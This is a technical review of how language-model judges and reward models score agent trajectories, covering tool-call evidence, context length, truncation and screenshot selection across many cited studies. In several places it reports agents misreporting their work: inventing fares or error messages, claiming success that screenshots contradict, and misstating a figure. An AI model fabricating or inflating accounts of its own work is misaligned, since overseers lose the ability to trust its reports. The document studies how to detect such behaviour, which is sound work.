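In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how much judges rely on the details of tool use. They took recorded runs from four benchmarks and replaced groups of tool calls and their results with a single higher-level action, without changing the agent's behaviour or the correct verdict. Across seven models and four ways of prompting them, 31.0% of the verdicts that had been correct with the full record became wrong or unusable. Across this and two other ways of hiding evidence, restoring the evidence recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

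The 31.0% overstates the drop in accuracy because it leaves out verdicts that changed from wrong to correct. The experiment also hides the calls together with their results, so it can't show which of the two mattered more. Its most useful finding is that when models lost a correct verdict because the evidence was missing, those that judged directly mostly gave a wrong verdict, while those told to identify their evidence first were more likely to give none. On one benchmark, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18.3% of its correct verdicts when it judged directly and 33.2% when it had to identify evidence. The larger loss may do less harm, because a developer can discard a trajectory without a verdict or send it to a human, whereas a wrong verdict goes straight into the training data.

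### Whether to include the reasoning

Reasoning text can sway a judge even when it adds no evidence. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluent reasoning leads weak judges to overrate wrong answers, and that well-written but misleading reasoning can fool strong judges too.

Removing the reasoning hurts performance, though, at least for trained scorers. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter scorer to pick the best of 26 attempts at fixing a software bug. When the scorer saw the full trajectory and the final code patch, its picks fixed 42.8% of the bugs. Leaving out the agent's reasoning appears to have lowered this to 41.4%, and leaving out the whole trajectory lowered it to 37.6%. The calls and their results therefore seem to account for most of the trajectory's benefit.

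Jain and colleagues also looked at one incorrect fix that the scorer accepted. The two passages with the highest attention weights were a list of things the agent said it had done, such as reproducing the issue, and an announcement that the fix worked. Attention weights don't prove that these passages led the scorer to accept the fix, and this is a single example, but it shows how a scorer could learn to rely on an agent's confidence instead of checking the code.

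The evidence that better agents mislead judges more is weaker. *MobileGym* (2026) trains agents to operate phones. In a manual check of 118 trajectories, its judge was wrong on seven from the trained agent (11.9%) and five from the untrained agent (8.5%). The paper suggests that the trained agent's more complex trajectories contain more declarative statements that could mislead the judge. But the difference is only two errors, and a second judge, GPT-5.4, made the same total number of errors, split differently between the two agents.

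These results favour leaving the reasoning out of an outcome scorer's input if the observations are complete. Leaving it out lowered performance by 0.4 points overall for Xia and colleagues' scorer and by about 1.4 for Jain and colleagues'. Both were trained scorers that picked the best of several attempts. A persuasive false claim can do more harm when a prompted judge filters training data, so the case for leaving the reasoning out is stronger there. The reasoning is worth keeping if the score is about the reasoning itself, for example whether the agent had a good reason to search again, or if it is the only record of missing observations.

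### A judge that checks answers against tool results

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ParaAgent*, built a judge along these lines to provide part of the reward for training a tool-using agent. It reads the task, the tool calls with their results, and the final answer, but not the agent's reasoning. It gives three separate verdicts:

- Utility: do the tool results contain enough evidence for the parts of the task that need outside data? The judge has to ignore the final answer here.
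- Faithfulness: do the tool results support the claims in the answer that are supposed to come from them?
- Quality: does the answer provide everything the user asked for, correctly and in a usable form?

Each verdict can be yes, partial or no, but only a yes counts as a pass. The combination determines the reward for the answer:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three pass | 1.5 |
| Faithfulness passes, and one of the other two fails | 0.5 |
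| Faithfulness fails, but there is enough evidence | 0 |
| There isn't enough evidence, and at least one other verdict fails | −0.5 |

In the booking example, suppose the customer only asks for the cheapest fare. An agent that searches and correctly reports 140 dollars gets 1.5. If it searches but reports 120, it gets 0 because its answer contradicts the search result. If it never searches and makes up a plausible fare, it gets −0.5. Under the judge's instructions, a missing result also doesn't prove that a particular call failed or why, so the agent can't excuse itself by inventing an error message.

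The scheme has a weakness when the tools really fail. An agent that honestly reports the failure passes on faithfulness but fails on the other two, so it gets −0.5. An agent that invents a fare instead also gets −0.5, so this part of the reward doesn't favor honesty. Yue and colleagues intended their tasks to be completable, so this may rarely have mattered to them. A developer whose tools often fail would need to give the honest report a higher reward.

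Yue and colleagues compared the judge with human labels on 100 trajectories and found that it agreed on 89% of them for quality, 83% for faithfulness and 81% for utility. The reward depends on all three verdicts, and from these figures, the judge could have matched the human labels on all three for anywhere between 53% and 81% of the trajectories. Some of its mistakes wouldn't change the reward, because several combinations of verdicts give the same value. They didn't compare the judge with a version that could read the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how much leaving the reasoning out helped.

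*EVIDENT* (2026) evaluates whether agents that operate screens base their answers on evidence. A judge model labeled 27 trajectories "Hallucinated Success", and three human annotators then reviewed the screenshots, the actions, the final answer and a list of the evidence the task required. All three agreed with the label in 25 cases. The paper notes that this doesn't show how many cases the judge missed.

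### A layout for one step

A developer can apply the distinction by labelling each field in the scorer's input. Here is step 4 of the airline booking, with made-up tool output:

```
STEP 4 OF 5

CLAIM (the agent's reasoning; leave out if not needed)
  She has confirmed.

ATTEMPT (the agent's action; does not show the result)
  Book reservation
    Flight:     B, 20 May, economy
    Bags:       2, of which 1 paid
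    Insurance:  no
    Payment:    190 dollars, card on file

EVIDENCE (returned by the booking tool)
  Reservation created
    Flight:     B, 20 May, economy
    Bags:       2, of which 1 paid
    Insurance:  none
    Charged:    190 dollars, card on file
```

The evidence confirms the flight, the bags and the payment, but the evidence of the customer's consent is in step 3. If the airline had declined her card, the claim and the attempt would be the same, but the evidence would be different. For a booking on a website, the evidence would be the URL and the page that loaded after the click, as a screenshot or an accessibility tree. In step 5, the agent's message that the booking is complete would go under "claim", and the scorer would check it against the reservation above.

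## How scoring accuracy changes as the transcript grows

A long transcript can lower a scorer's accuracy in two ways. It may exceed the context window, the maximum number of tokens (pieces of text or image) a model can read at once, or it may fit but the scorer may overlook or misread evidence in it. A larger window fixes only the first problem, so a developer whose scorer does badly on long trajectories needs to know which problem is occurring.

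### When the transcript doesn't fit

Simple arithmetic shows whether a transcript will overflow. If W is the size of the window, R the number of tokens reserved for the instructions, the task and the scorer's answer, and c the average length of a step, the number of steps that fit is

k = (W − R) / c, rounded down

Suppose a trajectory has 60 steps averaging 2,500 tokens, or 150,000 tokens. A 128,000-token window with 8,000 tokens reserved has room for 48 steps, so 12 must be left out. If the scorer writes a long analysis before its verdict and needs 28,000 tokens reserved, only 40 steps fit. The average step length can also mislead, because a single 30,000-token web page takes up as much room as 12 ordinary steps.

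The developer also has to decide how to handle a trajectory that is too long. Rejecting it is risky in reinforcement learning, because the agent would learn to stop within 48 steps even on tasks that need 60. Cutting or summarizing the transcript avoids this, but may remove the evidence the verdict depends on.

Screenshots fill a window quickly. Wan and colleagues measured the largest single input that three judges of computer-use agents sent to their models, and extended the trend to 128,000 tokens:

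| Judge | What it reads | Largest input at 52 images | Images at which it reaches 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | Many screenshots in one input | About 80,000 tokens | About 90 |
| OS-Themis | A record that several agents share and that grows with the trajectory | About 48,000 tokens | About 160 |
| SeekJudge | A few lines of text per step, with single screenshots on request | About 12,000 tokens | About 700 |

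If token use grows linearly, each extra image adds about 1,300 tokens for CUAJudge, 700 for OS-Themis and 200 for SeekJudge. The median *AgentHorizon* task, with 121 screenshots, would overflow a 128,000-token window with CUAJudge but not with the other two. The figures in the last column are extrapolations and don't set aside any tokens as a reserve.

### Accuracy on longer inputs

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well scorers judge text trajectories that do fit. Its benchmark, Plan-RewardBench, has 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair start from the same tools and user request, and the scorer has to pick the better one, so guessing gives 50%. A panel of language models labeled the pairs. Two people also judged 291 of them and agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.71 to 0.86, depending on the kind of task. The best scorer, Qwen-Plus,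 averaged 70.0%.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the pairs by input length, from under 4,000 tokens to over 32,000. Accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several scorers did worse than guessing. It fell most steeply for judges that read both trajectories in one prompt, and more smoothly for reward models that score each trajectory separately.

Comparing two trajectories in one prompt nearly doubles the amount of text. If ℓ is length in tokens and τ_A and τ_B are the two trajectories, the input lengths are

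- scoring one trajectory: ℓ(tool descriptions) + ℓ(τ_A)
- comparing two: ℓ(tool descriptions) + ℓ(τ_A) + ℓ(τ_B)

In the benchmark's longest category, an average trajectory takes about 6,500 tokens, including 1,400 for the tool descriptions. A prompt with both trajectories takes about 11,700 tokens. The window in the earlier example, which held 48 steps of one trajectory, would hold only 24 steps of each if it had to fit both.

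Part of the difference between the two kinds of scorer may come from how much text each reads at once. No single trajectory in the benchmark is longer than 29,622 tokens, even with its tool descriptions, so the group above 32,000 presumably counts both trajectories in a pair. A reward model that scored them separately would have read only about half that length at a time, so its smoother decline doesn't show that it reads long inputs better. The longest group probably contains few pairs, since the average trajectory is much shorter, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

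*LongRM* (2025) reports an even earlier decline on a benchmark of long inputs that are not agent trajectories. The benchmark has 150 test cases in each of seven length ranges, up to 128,000 tokens. Most reward models did well on inputs under 1,000 tokens, but all of them fell below 50% accuracy at 4,000. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B got none of the long-form reasoning cases right. Guessing would have done better, so the model may have stopped giving usable verdicts.

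Accuracy starts to fall at different lengths in the two benchmarks, so neither gives a safe length for scorers in general. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of long inputs often lengthen them artificially, whereas agent trajectories grow long through planning, tool results and conversation. A developer would have to measure the limit on trajectories like their own.

### Whether longer trajectories are also harder

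Long trajectories often come from difficult tasks, so lower accuracy on them doesn't prove that length is the cause. The table shows the average accuracy of the 12 general-purpose judges on Plan-RewardBench, with the categories in order of length:

| Category | Average tokens per trajectory | Average turns | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, one request, easy | 1,200 | 7.1 | 77.7% |
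| No suitable tool for the request | 1,400 | 2.2 | 61.4% |
| Refusing unsafe requests | 1,700 | 8.3 | 67.4% |
| Planning, several requests, easy | 3,400 | 11.9 | 67.5% |
| Planning, one request, hard | 4,300 | 13.5 | 67.1% |
| Recovering from tool errors | 4,500 | 15.4 | 66.9% |
| Planning, several requests, hard | 6,500 | 20.9 | 58.1% |

Among the planning tasks, accuracy falls as the trajectories get longer. But the longer tasks are also harder, with more complex constraints, so we can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. The cases without a suitable tool have some of the shortest trajectories and the second-lowest accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that judges in these cases often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly, an error unrelated to length.

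Judges also differ widely in how much their accuracy changes. GPT-5's accuracy on planning with several requests fell from 64.0% on the easy tasks to 45.8% on the hard ones. Qwen-Plus scored 68.4% and 68.8%, so the extra length and difficulty don't seem to have affected it.

Counting turns instead of tokens gives a different picture:

| Turns | Judges that compare both trajectories | Reward models that score each separately |
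|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

The judges were more accurate on trajectories with over 30 turns than on those with five or fewer, even though their accuracy dropped most steeply when the researchers grouped the pairs by token count. Both results can be true because a turn can be one line or a page of tool output. Many of the shortest trajectories also come from the category of tasks with no suitable tool, which is difficult for reasons other than length.

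Some mistakes become more likely in a long trajectory because the scorer has to connect events that are far apart. When a user changed the request partway through, weak judges often gave credit for completing the original plan. In the booking example, if the customer moved her flight to 21 May after the agent had searched for 20 May, a judge that missed her message would accept a booking for 20 May. Judges also often overlooked a safety violation at the end of a long series of harmless turns. A scorer can make either mistake even when the whole transcript fits in its context window.

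### Adding screenshots to a fixed case

To measure the effect of a longer input by itself, a researcher has to add material without changing the task, the evidence or the correct verdict. Wan and colleagues did this with screenshots:

1. They started with the 278 trajectories in their own benchmark and kept the 123 whose outcome a single screenshot could settle. An agent running GPT-5.5 made the selection.
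2. They gave that decisive screenshot to CUAJudge, running on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-VL-8B. CUAJudge reads all of its images in one pass.
3. They added other screenshots from the same trajectory, in order, and measured how the verdicts changed as the number of images grew.
4. They repeated the test with noise images that took up the same number of tokens but contained nothing readable.

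With real screenshots, F1 fell from 68 to 61, even though the decisive screenshot was always included. With noise images, F1 stayed level up to eight images and then rose. Since both versions had the same number of tokens, Wan and colleagues conclude that competing content, not length, caused the decline. They suggest that the noise may have helped by giving the model room for extra computation.

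The real screenshots made the judge accept more trajectories. Its recall rose slightly, but its precision fell from 56% to 45%. This is especially bad for filtering, because most of the accepted trajectories would now be failures. Precision may have fallen because screenshots from the middle of a task show partial progress, which the judge may mistake for completion. For example, a page with the right flight and price looks much the same before and after payment.

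The result comes from one judge and one small model, so it may not hold for stronger ones. The test also leaves out every case that needs more than one screenshot, where an extra screenshot might supply missing evidence that outweighs the distraction. Finally, noise is unusually easy to ignore. Readable screenshots from an unrelated task would have shown whether the judge was confused by similar content or by any readable content.

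Still, the experiment shows that accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of tokens. It also suggests an easy test for other scorers, in which a developer takes cases with known evidence, adds the rest of the trajectory, and counts the verdicts that change.

### The final screenshot or the whole process

Showing only the final screenshot removes the competing images, but also any evidence that was visible only earlier. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the two choices, using the example of an agent that books a flight to London. The last page may show that the ticket is booked, but not whether the agent chose the right date and time.

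They tested judges on *AgentRewardBench* and on attempts at 339 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks that uses hand-written rules to check success. Each judge received either the last screenshot or all of them. The World State Model is their own trained judge:

| Judge | Screenshots | AgentRewardBench precision | AgentRewardBench NPV | OSWorld precision | OSWorld NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
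| GPT-4o | Last | 68.1% | 92.3% | 46.3% | 88.2% |
| GPT-4o | All | 72.1% | 92.2% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Last | 64.5% | 94.2% | 41.5% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | All | 26.2% | 83.0% | 26.8% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Last | 64.1% | 90.3% | 37.3% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | All | 25.4% | 83.8% | 20.0% | 81.7% |
| World State Model | All | 71.6% | 91.2% | 73.9% | 90.5% |

GPT-4o judged more accurately when it saw all the screenshots instead of only the last one, especially on OSWorld, where its precision rose by 28.3 points. The two untrained Qwen models became much worse. Their NPV of over 80% mostly reflects how often the agents failed. For a judge that accepts at random, precision equals the success rate and NPV equals the failure rate, so the two add up to 100%. On OSWorld, the smaller Qwen model's figures add up to 122.5% with only the last screenshot but 101.7% with all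 of them, which is barely better than chance.

The larger Qwen model has ten times as many parameters as the smaller one but did almost as badly. *LongRM* similarly found that an 8-billion-parameter model nearly matched 70-billion-parameter models on long text inputs. Using a larger model is therefore not a reliable way to improve scoring accuracy on long transcripts.

Sun and colleagues attribute the decline to too little pretraining on long sequences of high-resolution screenshots. The screenshots probably also brought the models close to the limit of their 32,000-token window, so overflow and misreading may both have contributed. At CUAJudge's rate of about 1,300 tokens per image, that window would hold about 25 screenshots, though the rate varies with the model and the resolution.

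### What training on long sequences changes

Sun and colleagues built the World State Model by training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to go through a trajectory screenshot by screenshot before giving a verdict. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, which contained a caption for each screenshot, the reasoning and the verdict. The researchers kept 860 examples in which the verdict matched OSWorld's rules, and added 1,000 descriptions of what changed between the screenshots before and after an action.

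With all the screenshots, training raised the model's precision from 25.4% to 71.6% on *AgentRewardBench* and from 20.0% to 73.9% on OSWorld. Without the descriptions of changes, the trained model still reached 69.1% and 71.1%, so most of the improvement came from the annotated trajectories. The trained model's average precision on *AgentRewardBench* also rose with more of the intermediate screenshots, while the untrained model's fell.

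The training trajectories came from 43 Chrome tasks in OSWorld, which overlap with the 339 test tasks. On professional and office software alone, where there was no overlap, precision still rose from 23.5% to 69.3%. On *CUARewardBench*, however, the World State Model was less accurate than the same model before training. The training taught the model to judge as well as to read long inputs, so it may have improved verdicts on short inputs too.

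The choice of judge had a large effect on agent training. Sun and colleagues started with an agent that completed 13.0% of OSWorld's tasks in VS Code, a code editor. It completed 11.6% after reinforcement learning with verdicts from the untrained 72-billion-parameter model, and 34.8% after reinforcement learning with verdicts from the World State Model. A human expert could do these tasks in fewer than 20 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how the trained judge would handle hundreds of screenshots.

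The untrained models in this comparison are also old. The newer Qwen 3.6 27B did far better than chance on *AgentHorizon* when it read the logs in one pass. *AgentHorizon* is a different benchmark with a different measure, but the result suggests that open models no longer typically fall to near chance.

Software engineering provides a larger example of a scorer trained on long text transcripts. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion at a time, to read a coding agent's full trajectory and answer YES or NO. The score is the probability of YES relative to the two answers together:

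r = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO))

When a trained scorer chose the best of 32 attempts at each of the 500 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified, the success rate of one agent model, Qwen3-Coder-Flash, rose from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max rose from 67.0% to 74.6%. A trained scorer can therefore get useful information from complete coding transcripts. But these gains don't show how much a longer context window helps, because they also depend on the amount and mix of training data.

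Scorers trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could do worse when they had more attempts to choose from, because a single failed attempt with a mistakenly high score can be chosen over the successful ones. Those trained on more than 20,000 generally kept improving as the number of attempts grew. Shum and colleagues suggest that software tasks may need more training data than ordinary reasoning tasks because many rounds of interaction allow a much wider variety of trajectories. Enlarging the scorer's context window may therefore help little unless long trajectories are also added to the training data.

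More training data also made the scorer's confidence more reliable. Calibration error, the gap between a scorer's stated confidence and how often it is right, was 0.481 with 500 training examples, about seven times as high as with 100,000. But going from 25,000 to 100,000 examples barely improved the scorer's ability to choose the best attempt.

Scorers with similar best-of-n results can differ in how well they work as rewards for training. Shum and colleagues compared two early scorers that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points but differed by 0.095 in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. In reinforcement learning, performance improved steadily with the scorer that had higher AUC and better calibration, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed. A longer context window could also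 leave best-of-n results unchanged while making the scores better or worse as rewards.

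## Truncating the transcript or selecting steps from it

If a scorer misses evidence in a long transcript, the developer can shorten the transcript. The simplest way is to keep only the end, while more selective methods search the whole transcript for the parts that matter to the task.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest refundable fare from New York to Seattle on a travel website and stop at the payment page. It takes 40 steps, with a screenshot after each. At step 8 it ticks a box to show only refundable fares, and the ticked box stays visible until step 12, when the agent chooses a flight. The payment page at step 40 shows the flight, the date and the total price, but not whether the fare is refundable. A scorer needs at least one of screenshots 8 to 12 to confirm that the agent chose a refundable fare.

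### Keeping only the end

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, measured what an early judge of web agents lost when it saw only the end of a run. The judge was GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images. It received the task, the agent's answer and the last k screenshots, but not the list of actions. The researchers varied k on 300 tasks and compared the verdicts with human labels:

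| Screenshots | Tasks the judge accepted | Agreement with humans | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 47.7% | 75.3% | 0.51 |
| Last 2 | 55.3% | 79.7% | 0.59 |
| Last 3 | 54.3% | 81.3% | 0.62 |
| All | 58.3% | 85.3% | 0.70 |

This comparison is unusually clean because only the number of screenshots changed. Human annotators marked 59.1% of the tasks in the full benchmark as successful. If the share was the same for these 300, the judge's precision was about 86% with one screenshot and 88% with all of them, while its recall rose from about 69% to 87%. Truncation therefore mostly made the judge reject successes. A developer filtering training data with one screenshot per trajectory would have lost many good trajectories but let in few extra failures.

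However, no run in this test was longer than 15 steps. On longer desktop tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o had much lower precision when it saw only the last screenshot, so truncation can also lead a reward model to accept many failed runs as successful.

Simple arithmetic shows when a cut by position loses a piece of evidence. If the evidence is last visible at step j of a T-step trajectory, the last k screenshots contain it only if

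k ≥ T − j + 1

In the example, k has to be at least 40 − 12 + 1 = 29 to include screenshot 12. The last 10 screenshots don't show the ticked box. The last 30, which Rosset and colleagues give as the default limit for WebVoyager's judge, include screenshots 11 and 12, but two more steps at the payment page would push both out. The developer can raise k, but this brings back the competing screenshots that lowered accuracy in Wan and colleagues' padding experiment.

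### Keeping all the text and the latest screenshot

Text usually takes up much less room than images, so another option is to keep all the text and drop the old screenshots. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a web agent this way. The agent reads all of its earlier reasoning and actions, but only the most recent screenshot. A process reward model scores each proposed action from the task, the action history and the current screenshot, marked where the agent wants to click. The reward model can't see the action's result, because the training procedure doesn't carry out the proposed actions.

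In one test, training on these scores from a 4-billion-parameter scorer raised the agent's success rate on WebVoyager tasks from 27.5% to 36.6%. Training with a rule that rewarded only actions matching those in a successful trajectory raised it to 34.7%. The test didn't compare different numbers of screenshots, so it doesn't show what older screenshots would have added.

The current page is often enough for a step scorer, which only has to judge whether the next click makes sense there. Scoring the outcome is harder. In the fare example, the text would show that the agent clicked the refundable box, but not whether the website applied the filter. The same gap misled Logeswaran and colleagues' judge.

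### Removing the parts of images that repeat

Consecutive screenshots often look nearly the same, so a developer can also keep every screenshot and remove the repeated parts. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, turned each trajectory into a video with one frame per step. They trained a scorer that reads only the task and the video, without the agent's reasoning or actions. A vision model divides each frame into small patches, and two rules decide which patches the scorer receives:

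- Spatial pruning links neighbouring patches that look alike and drops any linked region of more than 40 patches, such as a blank background.
- Temporal pruning compares each patch with the last one it kept at the same position, and drops the new patch if the two are almost identical (a cosine similarity above 0.9999).

In the fare example, temporal pruning would keep the patch with the box when the tick appears at step 8, drop it while nothing changes there, and keep that position again when a new page loads. The scorer would have to infer from the step 8 patch that the box was still ticked in between. This method doesn't require guessing which screenshots are relevant, but it saves little when the agent scrolls, because nearly every position then shows something new.

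With a 4-billion-parameter scorer, accuracy was 77.6% with spatial pruning alone, 80.3% with temporal pruning alone and 80.1% with both. Song and colleagues suspect that spatial pruning sometimes removes small details that decide the outcome. But it saves more memory than temporal pruning. Training on 50 frames took about 56 gigabytes with spatial pruning, 68 with temporal pruning and 50 with both.

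The memory saved by pruning made it possible to use sharper images. An 8-billion-parameter scorer reached 84.7% accuracy on pruned frames at 720p and 81.5% at 360p. Without pruning, the full-resolution videos didn't fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU, so these results don't measure how much pruning itself reduces accuracy.

Song and colleagues also compared their scorer with judges that read only one or two screenshots. On Mac and Windows tasks, the 8-billion-parameter video scorer reached 89.0% accuracy. Its base model, without further training, reached 68.0% when prompted with the last screenshot and 78.2% with the first and last. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra frames, because only the video scorer was trained to score trajectories. The test sets also seem to differ. The reported accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 75% of trajectories were successes in the screenshot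 judges' set, but 50% in the video scorer's. A judge that accepted every trajectory would therefore have been about 75% accurate on the screenshot judges' set.

### Selecting screenshots by relevance

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a judge called WebJudge that selects screenshots from anywhere in the trajectory. It works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements that the task states explicitly. For the fare task, these would include the route, a refundable fare and the lowest price.
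2. The model describes each screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how relevant it is to completing the task. WebJudge keeps every screenshot rated 3 or higher.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the selected screenshots with the reasons for selecting them, and the full list of actions.

WebJudge leaves out the agent's final answer because Xue and colleagues found that these answers often contained invented claims. The instructions for the last step are strict about filters. If the task asks for prices from 25 to 200 dollars and the agent sets the filter to 0 to 200, the task counts as a failure. Typing all the requirements into a search box usually isn't enough either. The judge therefore needs a screenshot that shows the refundable box ticked, and its verdict depends on whether step 2 keeps that screenshot.

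The researchers tested WebJudge on six web agents attempting 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The table shows how often each judge agreed with human labels when it used o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. In the last column, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to select screenshots replaces o4-mini in step 2.

| Agent | Last screenshot and actions | WebVoyager's judge | WebJudge | WebJudge, trained selector |
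|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 79.7% | – | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Agent-E | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Browser Use | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 84.3% |
| Operator | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% | 86.3% |
| Average | 79.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% | 87.0% |

WebJudge beat the other two judges on every agent. Its lead over the last-screenshot judge was largest on Claude Computer Use 3.7 and Operator, an OpenAI agent whose runs often produced more than 100 screenshots. When Xue and colleagues grouped Operator's runs by length, they found that agreement with humans fell considerably on longer runs for the last-screenshot judge and WebVoyager's judge, but WebJudge's agreement was still relatively high at 80 steps.

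Selection probably helped on these long runs, but raw agreement isn't a reliable way to compare runs of different lengths. Operator's failed runs took nearly twice as many steps as its successful ones, so its longest runs contain more failures, and a strict judge can agree with humans on them by rejecting nearly everything. Kappa, which corrects for this, is about 0.65 for SeeAct and 0.66 for Operator, calculated from the success rates that the humans and WebJudge assigned. WebJudge was therefore about as reliable on Operator's long runs as on SeeAct's, which were limited to 25 steps.

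WebJudge's lead over WebVoyager's judge may also come partly from ignoring the agent's final answer. WebVoyager's judge reads that answer but not the agent's actions, and Xue and colleagues name invented claims in the answers as a main reason for its low agreement.

### WebJudge's precision and recall

Xue and colleagues also ran WebJudge on *AgentRewardBench*. The first row below is the most precise model-based scorer from the benchmark's original paper, which reads the final page as an accessibility tree:

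| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 72.4 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o with the trained selector | 75.7% | 58.0% | 65.6 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 60.4 |

With o4-mini, WebJudge came close to the 83.8% precision of the benchmarks' own hand-written rules, which makes it attractive for filtering training data on websites that have no such rules. But it rejected more than half of the successful attempts, and accepted only 17.3% of those on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. This makes it less suitable for reinforcement learning, where rejected attempts also affect training.

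The two middle rows give the best evidence of how much the selector matters, because they differ only in the model that described and selected the screenshots. GPT-4o listed the key points and gave the verdict in both. The trained selector raised precision by 2.0 points but lowered recall by 13.2. It may have dropped screenshots that the judge needed to confirm a success, or its descriptions may have been less useful. On the live websites, the same change raised agreement by 1.0 to 2.6 points for the three agents whose trajectories weren't in the selector's training data. A developer should therefore test a selector on the kind of trajectories it will be used on.

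WebJudge also needs one model call per screenshot plus two more. With the trained selector, only two calls go to the large model, however long the trajectory is.

### Selecting screenshots for each requirement

WebJudge gives each screenshot a single rating. The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues built, instead rates each screenshot separately against every criterion in its scoring rubric. The ratings form a relevance matrix R, in which R(t, i) is the relevance of screenshot t to criterion i. With made-up ratings from 0 to 10, part of the matrix for the fare task could look like this:

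| Screenshot | Right route and date | Refundable fare | Cheapest such fare | Reached the payment page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Search form filled in | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8. Refundable box ticked | 6 | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| 12. Flight chosen | 6 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 25. Extras page | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 40. Payment page | 8 | 2 | 3 | 10 |

For each criterion, the verifier keeps the k highest-rated screenshots. If two are tied, it chooses the later one, which is more likely to show the current state. If a criterion has a screenshot rated above 7, the verifier can also ignore earlier ones rated below 5.

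Choosing screenshots separately for each criterion reserves places for every requirement. If the verifier kept the five most relevant screenshots overall, it might keep five views of the payment page and drop the one showing the refundable box. In a typical case with 47 screenshots, three criteria and k = 5, the verifier kept 10 different screenshots and made 65 model calls, most of which can run in parallel.

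The verifier then scores the rubric twice. The first pass uses only the agent's text and actions, so it might give credit for clicking the refundable box. The second adds the selected screenshots, which override the agent's claims wherever the two conflict. A difference between the two scores suggests that the agent may have made something up. In one case, an agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, although the paper's abstract on the screen showed 2.8%.

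To test the verifier, Rosset and colleagues assembled *CUAVerifierBench*, a set of trajectories with human labels for both process and outcome. In-house experts labelled 140 of them, and annotators managed by Browserbase, a company that provides browsers for agents, labelled another 106. All of them came from Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. The table shows agreement on outcomes, with the false-positive rate as the share of failures that each judge accepted:

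| Judge | Model | Kappa, in-house | False positives, in-house | Kappa, Browserbase | False positives, Browserbase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 0.31 | 45% | 0.13 | 60% |
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-5.2 | 0.43 | 10% | 0.36 | 28% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 0.44 | 22% | 0.26 | 40% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 7% | 0.31 | 26% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 1% | 0.58 | 8% |

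The verifier scores better in the Browserbase figures than it does against independent labels. The annotators first judged each trajectory on their own, then saw the verifier's verdict and could change their labels. The table uses these later labels. Against the independent labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, compared with 0.57 between two annotators, and it rejected 62% of the trajectories that humans had passed. The claim that it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore depends on the labels they gave after seeing its verdict.

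Some of those changes were real corrections. One annotator had passed an agent looking for the cheapest used Porsche that matched several conditions, but the verifier identified a cheaper one visible in the filtered results.

### How much of the improvement comes from selection

The Universal Verifier differs from the other judges in its model, its rubric, its two scoring passes and its choice of screenshots. Rosset and colleagues didn't test it with the rubric but without screenshot selection, so they didn't directly measure what selection adds. They credit the screenshot scoring in one place and the rubric, two-pass scoring and structured outcome check in another. They also estimate that good rubric design produced about half of the gain in kappa during development.

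Much of the low false-positive rate comes from the model the judge runs on. Switching WebVoyager's judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 cut its false-positive rate on the in-house set from 45% to 10%. The Universal Verifier accepted 36% of failures when it ran entirely on GPT-4o, and 15% on o4-mini. A developer using an older or cheaper model shouldn't expect a rate near zero.

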